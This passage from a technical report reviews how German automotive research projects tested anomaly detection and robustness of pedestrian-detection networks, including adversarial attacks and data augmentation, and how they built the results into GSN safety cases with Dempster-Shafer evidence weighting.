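| Ensemble | 17.7% | 3.4% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| Extra "unknown" class | 36.8% | 7.6% | 9.2% | 5.9% |
| Image reconstruction | 52.3% | 12.9% | 37.2% | 9.5% |
| Entropy training | 85.5% | 34.5% | 85.1% | 54.2% |

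Ensembles and dropout did badly, though engineers often recommend them for estimating uncertainty. Dropout did better in an earlier test by Chan and colleagues. It scored 55% on LostAndFound, where only 0.7% of pixels were anomalous, so uncertainty did rise on many of the anomalous objects. The obstacle track has more varied road surfaces, and Chan, Uhlemeyer and colleagues suspect that dropout reacts to these rather than to the objects. If so, its uncertainty would indicate whether the whole scene is unfamiliar.

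The assumption is therefore unsafe for an ordinary network, but training can make it largely true. The result depends heavily on the training examples. The extra "unknown" class in the table was trained on unlabelled objects in Cityscapes and did far worse than the network trained on COCO. Even COCO cannot cover everything that might appear on a road.

Newer detectors have brought the pixel scores close to the maximum. *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) reports 96.6% on the anomaly track and 90.6% on the obstacle track, and *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) reports 95.9% and 95.5%. Object scores remain lower. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports 48.7% and 70.1% for a different detector. One large animal can contribute more pixels than dozens of small objects, so a detector can get a high pixel score and still miss many objects.

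High scores also do not carry over reliably to other data. UNO, a detector from 2024, scored 96.3% on the anomaly track. After training on Cityscapes, it scored 37.2% on the video images of ISSU, a larger benchmark from 2025, according to results listed by Delić and colleagues. To find 95% of the anomalous pixels there, it wrongly marked 92% of the normal ones. Laskar (2025) attributes such high false-positive rates mainly to anomalies the detectors miss entirely. SAFe scored 28.7% on the same images but wrongly marked only 20% of normal pixels. It scored much higher, 85.8%, on obstacles in the road. However, it needs 7.7 seconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h covers 107 m.

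Mu and colleagues argue that many detectors learn to spot unusual textures because their training images contain objects pasted in from other photographs. Such a detector may ignore a traffic cone in the driving lane, since cones are common at the roadside. To address this, Mu and colleagues moved background objects from Cityscapes onto the road in over 6,000 training images. Their detector did less well on very small obstacles, scoring 77.8% on a LostAndFound test where another detector reached 93.6%. The obstacle track is the more useful test for a car, because the car should avoid the cone whether or not the network recognises it.

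Unfamiliar weather and unknown objects can also occur together. Chan and colleagues collected 85 images of night scenes and extreme weather for *SegmentMeIfYouCan* but left them out of their numerical results. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) introduced a benchmark that combines both. Chan and colleagues warn that *SegmentMeIfYouCan* cannot be used to certify a system for the road, since it covers far too few kinds of anomaly and researchers may tune their methods to it.

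### Learning new classes

If an unknown object keeps appearing, engineers may want to teach it to the network. Chan, Uhlemeyer and colleagues tested a way to do this without labelling the new objects by hand. They trained a segmentation network on Cityscapes with people left out of its classes, so that people became the unknown objects. The procedure then had four steps:

1. A meta-model estimates the IoU of each predicted segment, and segments below 0.5 become suspects.
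2. A second network, trained to classify photographs, turns each suspect into a list of visual features.
3. A clustering algorithm groups suspects with similar features. The densest group becomes the new class, and its pixels receive provisional labels.
4. The segmentation network learns the new class from these labels. To limit forgetting, the training also uses some of the old images and penalises departures from the old network's predictions.

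The densest group contained 91 segments from 76 images, which the original network had mostly labelled as bicycles, motorcycles or cars. After retraining, the network recognised people with an IoU of 41% without training on any labelled people. The mean IoU of the old classes fell by only 0.4 percentage points, but the share of motorcycle pixels that the network found fell from 63% to 37%, and that of bicycle pixels from 87% to 71%. A safety engineer would have to repeat the tests for every old class before releasing the new version.

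The procedure also depends on first finding the suspect objects. Chan, Uhlemeyer and colleagues show an example in which the network labels a dog as road. The meta-model misses the dog but the entropy method detects it, so they propose using entropy training to find suspects. Even then, the method suits objects that become common, such as electric scooters. A single sofa in the road will not form a cluster, and the car must handle it on the first encounter.

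### Evidence for the detector and responses to an alarm

Burton and colleagues require proof that an OOD detector separates in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs, and that enough data supports this. How good the separation looks depends on the measure. On LostAndFound, the retrained network reached an AUROC of 98%, but it had to mark 9% of the normal pixels to find 95% of the anomalous ones. Since only 0.7% of the pixels were anomalous, about 93% of the marked pixels would be false alarms. Anomalies are probably much rarer in ordinary driving, so a test report should also give the number of false alarms per hour or kilometre.

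Showing that the data were sufficient is harder, because no dataset can contain every unknown object. Engineers can at least list the conditions and kinds of object they tested, and keep the test objects separate from the training objects. Valeo's detector would fall short because it was trained on synthetic images with one lighting condition.

The car also has to respond usefully to an alarm. Burton and colleagues mention handing control to a human driver, switching to another perception component or discarding the unfamiliar input. Nagel adds an emergency mode that ends automated driving as quickly as possible. Handing control to the driver makes sense when the car is about to leave its ODD and the driver has time to react. For an unknown object 30 m ahead, the car should brake or steer around it, which it can do without knowing the object's class. Discarding the image is risky in either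 case because it may also show a pedestrian.

Another sensor helps only if it still works in the conditions that triggered the alarm. In late 2021 Valeo worked on a fallback for a car that detects pedestrians mainly by lidar. If frost, snow or spray blocks part of the lidar's view, camera detections fill the gap. The design assumes that the camera is clear, and Nagel notes that the system should issue a warning if both sensors fail.

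## Testing robustness and building the results into a safety case

A pedestrian detector also has to work when noise, glare or an attacker has altered the image of a familiar scene. The project partners called a network brittle if small changes of this kind make it fail. Engineers can test for brittleness with image corruptions or adversarial attacks, and the two kinds of test support different claims.

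### Typical disturbances and worst cases

In a corruption test, engineers add a modelled disturbance, such as noise or motion blur, to the test images at several strengths and measure how far performance falls. If the modelled disturbance resembles what happens in a real camera, the result is an estimate of how robust the detector is to that disturbance. The test gives no information about disturbances the engineers did not model.

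In an adversarial test, an algorithm searches for the most harmful change within a size limit. The simplest search is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

*x*′ = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇ₓ*J*)

*J* is the network's error on the image *x*. Its gradient gives the direction in which changing each pixel value would increase the error, and FGSM moves every value by *ε* in that direction. Stronger attacks repeat this in many small steps. A successful attack proves that the network has a weakness, but doesn't establish how often a car would encounter it. Failing to find an attack is only weak evidence of robustness, because a better search might succeed.

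Klingner and Fingscheidt (2022) tested the same segmentation network against random noise and an adversarial attack, FGSM, in *Improved DNN Robustness by Multi-task Training with an Auxiliary Self-Supervised Task*. They measured the strength of each disturbance as the typical change in a pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255. At a strength of 1, which is hard to see, the network kept 98.6% of its performance under random noise but only 51% under FGSM. Good results in a noise test therefore don't show that a network can resist attacks.

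The share of performance kept is the mean IoU on disturbed images divided by the mean IoU on clean ones. In an invented example, detector A scores 80% on clean images and 60% under noise, so it keeps 75% of its performance. Detector B scores 60% and 48%, so it keeps 80%. B is more robust by this measure, but A scores higher in both conditions. A test report should therefore give the absolute scores as well as the ratio.

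A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that works on most images, so an attacker doesn't need the large amount of computing power required to compute a new disturbance for every video frame. *Improving Transferability of Generated Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Image Classification and Segmentation* (Hashemi, Bär and colleagues, 2022) describes a network trained to generate such patterns. With no pixel value changed by more than 5, one pattern cut the mean IoU of a Cityscapes network to 9.8%. A pattern developed on a different network still cut it to 14.8%, so keeping a network secret offers little protection. With a limit of 10, another pattern made the network produce a segmentation that the researchers had chosen in advance, with 93% of pixels matching.

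Hashemi and colleagues added these patterns directly to the image data. An attacker would need access to the camera's data stream, or some way of producing the same effect through the lens, which is probably much harder. They still recommend using such attacks to validate automated vehicles. Their chapter and the one by Klingner and Fingscheidt appeared in the same book as several project chapters, but neither lists KI Absicherung as a funder.

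### Training on disturbed images

AugMix is a way of making a network more robust by training it on randomly disturbed images. Varghese, Hümmer and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Optimization for DNN Model Compression and Corruption Robustness*, used a version of it with project funding. It works as follows:

1. Make three copies of a training image and apply four randomly chosen changes to each, such as a shift in colour or contrast.
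2. Blend the three copies with random weights.
3. Blend the result with the original image, again in a random proportion, so that the scene stays recognisable.
4. Train the network on the original image's labels, with an added penalty if its predictions for the original and the disturbed versions differ.

The penalty pushes the network towards giving the same answer when only the image quality changes. Varghese and colleagues tested the trained network with three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur. None of the seven was used in training, but a different kind of blur was, so the noise results are the better test of whether robustness carries over to new disturbances.

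They also compressed the network because a car's computer has limited memory and computing time. They removed 30% of the weights that could be removed and stored the rest in 8 bits each. The table gives the mean IoU on Cityscapes.

| Network | Clean images | Disturbed images | Share kept | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.8% | 44.0% | 63% | 237 MB |
| AugMix, uncompressed | 70.0% | 53.7% | 77% | 237 MB |
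| Compressed only | 62.6% | 35.8% | 57% | 52 MB |
| AugMix, then compressed | 64.3% | 37.1% | 58% | 52 MB |
| Compressed, then AugMix | 64.8% | 43.4% | 67% | 52 MB |
| Both at the same time | 68.1% | 52.5% | 77% | 52 MB |

AugMix added almost ten points to the score on disturbed images without lowering the score on clean ones. Compressing the network afterwards cut the score on disturbed images to 37.1%, below the original network's 44.0% and barely above the result of compression alone, probably because the retraining after weights were removed used only ordinary images. Applying AugMix and compression at the same time preserved most of the gain. For a safety case, engineers therefore have to test the compressed network that will run in the car, because a good result from before compression may no longer hold.

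Adversarial training applies a similar idea to attacks. At each training step, an algorithm attacks the current network, and the network then learns the correct labels for the attacked images. In mathematical terms, the training looks for weights *θ* that minimise the error under the worst disturbance *r* that the attack can find:

min over *θ* of the average of [ max over |*r*| ≤ *ε* of *J*(*x* + *r*, *y*; *θ*) ]

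The attack used in training only approximates the inner maximum, so the network may remain vulnerable to stronger or different attacks. Klingner and Fingscheidt also point out that training on attacked or altered images often lowers performance on clean ones. This matters for a pedestrian detector, which will process far more clean images than attacked ones.

### Adding a depth task

Klingner and Fingscheidt wanted to improve robustness without that drawback. They trained one network both to segment the image and to estimate the distance at every pixel. The two tasks share an encoder, and each has its own decoder. They trained the segmentation part on 2,975 labelled Cityscapes images.

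The depth part learned without labels from about 29,000 KITTI video frames. It predicted the distances in one frame, while another network estimated how the camera had moved between frames. Together, these estimates determine what the neighbouring frame should look like from the current position. The difference between this reconstruction and the real frame served as the training error. Engineers can discard the depth decoder after training, so the segmentation network takes no longer to run than before.

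Adding the depth task raised the mean IoU on clean Cityscapes images from 63.5% to 66.4% in one typical setting. The table gives the share of performance that each network kept in the same setting.

| Strength | Noise, without depth | Noise, with depth | FGSM, without depth | FGSM, with depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.6% | 99.5% | 51.0% | 59.3% |
| 4 | 75.1% | 88.1% | 29.6% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 44.7% | 65.4% | 9.6% | 33.4% |
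| 16 | 18.4% | 33.3% | 2.4% | 13.3% |

All four settings that the researchers tried gave similar gains, so the result does not depend on one particular setting. But when the depth task used Cityscapes videos instead of KITTI, the advantage under strong noise disappeared. At a noise strength of 8, the network kept 42.5%, slightly less than without the depth task. The researchers conclude that the data from another source matters more than the task itself. Resistance to FGSM still improved with Cityscapes videos, though by less.

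Even the better network lost two thirds of its performance under an FGSM attack of strength 8. Neither this study nor the one on compression reports robustness separately for pedestrians, so the mean over all classes may hide losses on small, distant people.

### From robustness tests to a safety argument

The evidence workstream "Brittleness of DNNs" (deep neural networks) was responsible for turning such methods into safety evidence, and Valeo supplied the safety engineer. According to Nagel, Valeo's team found in 2021 that the arguments for different disturbances were very similar, so it drew one reusable GSN pattern. To use it, engineers choose a disturbance, apply a model of it to test images, and compare the network's performance on the clean and disturbed versions.

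By mid-2022 the team had filled in this pattern three times, using Merantix's test tool for sun and brightness, Opel's for random noise, and neurocat's for local motion blur. The team applied the tests to a baseline network and to one trained with Volkswagen's version of AugMix, then rated and compared the two. Nagel publishes no scores or thresholds from this comparison. The results of Varghese and colleagues, some of whom worked at Volkswagen, are the closest published substitute, but they may have used a different network and different disturbances.

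Comparing networks without a threshold shows only which one is more robust. Burton and colleagues say the network must reach its required performance under all reasonable disturbances, at strengths that engineers derive from the ODD and the sensor. They recommend testing on real recordings of such effects as well as on altered images. In the Cityscapes test above, AugMix raised the mean IoU on disturbed images to 53.7%, but nobody has shown whether that is enough for the vehicle to brake in time.

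A second GSN graph covered development. It addressed two training measures, AugMix and an adversarial training method from the FZI research centre in Karlsruhe. For each, the team argued that it increases overall robustness and that its side effects are negligible. Valeo's engineers held four workshops with the developers to work out what each method contributed. Arguing for each measure separately keeps the graph simple but does not address how the measures affect one another. The compression results suggest that this gap matters, since a later training step can undo an earlier one.

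### Joining the partial arguments

These graphs cover only robustness, so the partners had to connect them to the claim that the car is safe. They started from dangerous actions of the whole system, such as failing to brake when a pedestrian is too close. For each action, they described how an error in pedestrian detection could cause it, naming a weakness such as brittleness, an event that triggers it, and the consequence. Each description led to a requirement for the network. Safety contracts then linked the robustness requirements to the brittleness graphs, which supplied the evidence.

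The team left out an argument that Valeo had drafted for a method called Meta LRP, because no experiment had shown that the argument could work in practice. The name apparently refers to layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique for estimating how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD*, a Continental presentation (Schwalbe, 2023), lists conditions for valid evidence that explain this decision. A method has to measure what the claim needs, be known to work, and be correctly applied. A method can meet the first condition on paper, in a well-drawn GSN graph, without meeting the second.

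The partners also dropped their first worked example, from 2020, about a monitor that would detect when the network classified a pedestrian using pixels outside the bounding box. They had found a place for it in the overall argument, but it was highly simplified and dealt with the monitor instead of the detector itself. It also followed a strategy they had abandoned in 2021, when they moved from three general lines of proof to building and joining smaller arguments. These omissions make the remaining safety case more credible because they show that the partners were willing to discard their own work.

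### Putting a number on the argument

A GSN graph shows which evidence supports a goal but not how strongly. Valeo tried to measure the strength of support with Dempster-Shafer theory. Experts judge how well the evidence supports each lower goal, and engineers turn these judgements into numbers. They then combine the numbers into a value for the top goal and translate that value into a verdict on whether to accept or reject the goal, and with how much certainty.

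The theory divides a total weight of 1 between "goal met", "goal not met" and "unknown". Suppose, as an invented example, that experts judge two tests of resistance to blur:

| | Met | Not met | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Second test | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Combined | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Dempster's rule, the standard way to combine such numbers, multiplies the weights of the two tests. The weight for "met" comes from the cases where both tests support the goal, or one supports it and the other is undecided, which gives 0.42 + 0.21 + 0.12 = 0.75. The cases where one test counts for "met" and the other for "not met" have a total weight of 0.07 + 0.06 = 0.13. The rule discards these contradictory cases and divides the remaining weights by their total, 0.87, so "met" becomes 0.75 / 0.87 = 0.86. Support for the goal then lies between 0.86 and 0.93, depending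 on how the unknown part is counted.

The combined result is more certain than the result of either test alone, which is reasonable only if the tests are independent. If both use the same unrealistic model of blur, the second test adds much less certainty than calculated.

Valeo first tried its method on a simplified argument with two disturbances and two datasets for each. In 2022 its engineers applied the method to the brittleness graph, covering two networks and two disturbances at three strengths. Nagel reports that this produced a clear rating based on experimental results but does not publish it.

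In *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021) studied a detector whose boxes sometimes failed to cover the whole pedestrian, a problem that independent tests would not solve. IoU can be misleading in this case because a box that cuts off an arm may score higher than an oversized box that covers the entire person. If the car stays outside every box, the oversized one is safer. They therefore proposed enlarging each box by the largest factors needed on the training data, which in their example were 1.9 for width and 1.2 for height.

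Their first safety argument concluded that the enlarged boxes would cover pedestrians on the road, on the premises that the training data represent the ODD faithfully and that the boxes cover every labelled pedestrian in those data. When the researchers translated the argument into formal logic and checked it with theorem-proving software, the conclusion did not follow. They had left out the premise that the labels cover the real pedestrians. They also had to state explicitly that if A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C.

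If we had full confidence in the first two premises, Dempster's rule could give full confidence in the conclusion even if the labels were wrong. Cheng and colleagues therefore treat the combined number as an upper bound. Similarly, if the brittleness graph in Valeo's trial omitted the premise that artificial motion blur resembles real blur, no calculation on the remaining boxes would reveal the omission. The project developed separate GSN patterns for the quality of datasets, including their fidelity, which could supply such a premise, but an engineer has to notice that it is needed.

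### Consensus on a method and a conditional yes

When the project ended, Fraunhofer IAIS announced that the project had created "an industry consensus" on a method for building safety arguments from evidence. This is the project's own assessment. Mercedes-Benz did not take part, so the consensus covers at most much of the German car industry.

Burton and colleagues argue that engineers can build a convincing safety case for such a network if the system's design explicitly allows for the network's weaknesses and they can determine the remaining failures with sufficient confidence. The safety case also requires a definition of how much remaining risk society and the law will accept, which the paper calls an open challenge. It lists combining numerical and qualitative evidence as a topic for future research.

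The two statements are compatible, since companies can agree on how to build an argument before anyone has completed one. The second condition is harder to meet, given the enormous amount of test data that the Wuppertal group calculated would be needed. Robustness tests help engineers find and reduce failures, but they do not measure how often failures will occur on the road.

### What later standards and projects took up

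Fraunhofer IAIS also announced that the results would go to ASAM, an association that develops standards for vehicle testing, and to the committee working on ISO/PAS 8800, a document on AI safety in road vehicles that ISO published in December 2024. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, four Bosch engineers (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) report that the then forthcoming document was inspired by the idea of "safety concerns", which are underlying weaknesses, such as brittleness, that can make a network fail. KI Absicherung organised much of its work around these concerns, but Bosch engineers had introduced the idea in a separate publication in 2020. The 2024 report is the clearest sign of influence. It is evidence that the idea spread, but it does not show that ISO adopted the project's tests or GSN patterns.

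The German project safe.trAIn applied the same idea to a driverless regional train. In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) describe how they would argue that the track-detection network is robust. They list disturbances the train could meet within its ODD, including sensor noise, bad weather, poor light and dirt on the lens. For each one, they create a test dataset and require the network to reach a minimum score. They also search for unlisted weaknesses, which addresses the main limit of corruption tests. The paper doesn't give the minimum scores, and neither does the published account of the brittleness workstream. A team of safety, AI and railway experts would have to set them according to how likely and how serious each condition is.

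Schnitzer and colleagues exclude adversarial attacks from the argument because the project's risk analysis rated the likelihood of such an attack as negligible. They add that researchers still disagree about whether testing for these attacks is useful. Excluding deliberate attacks is easier to defend for a train's camera data than for cars on public roads, where anyone can put a sticker on a stop sign. Abrecht and colleagues use a manipulated stop sign as their example of how brittleness can lead to an accident.

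Safe AI Engineering, another German research project, began in 2025 and extends the work on safety arguments to the whole life cycle of an AI function, from specification to use on the road.
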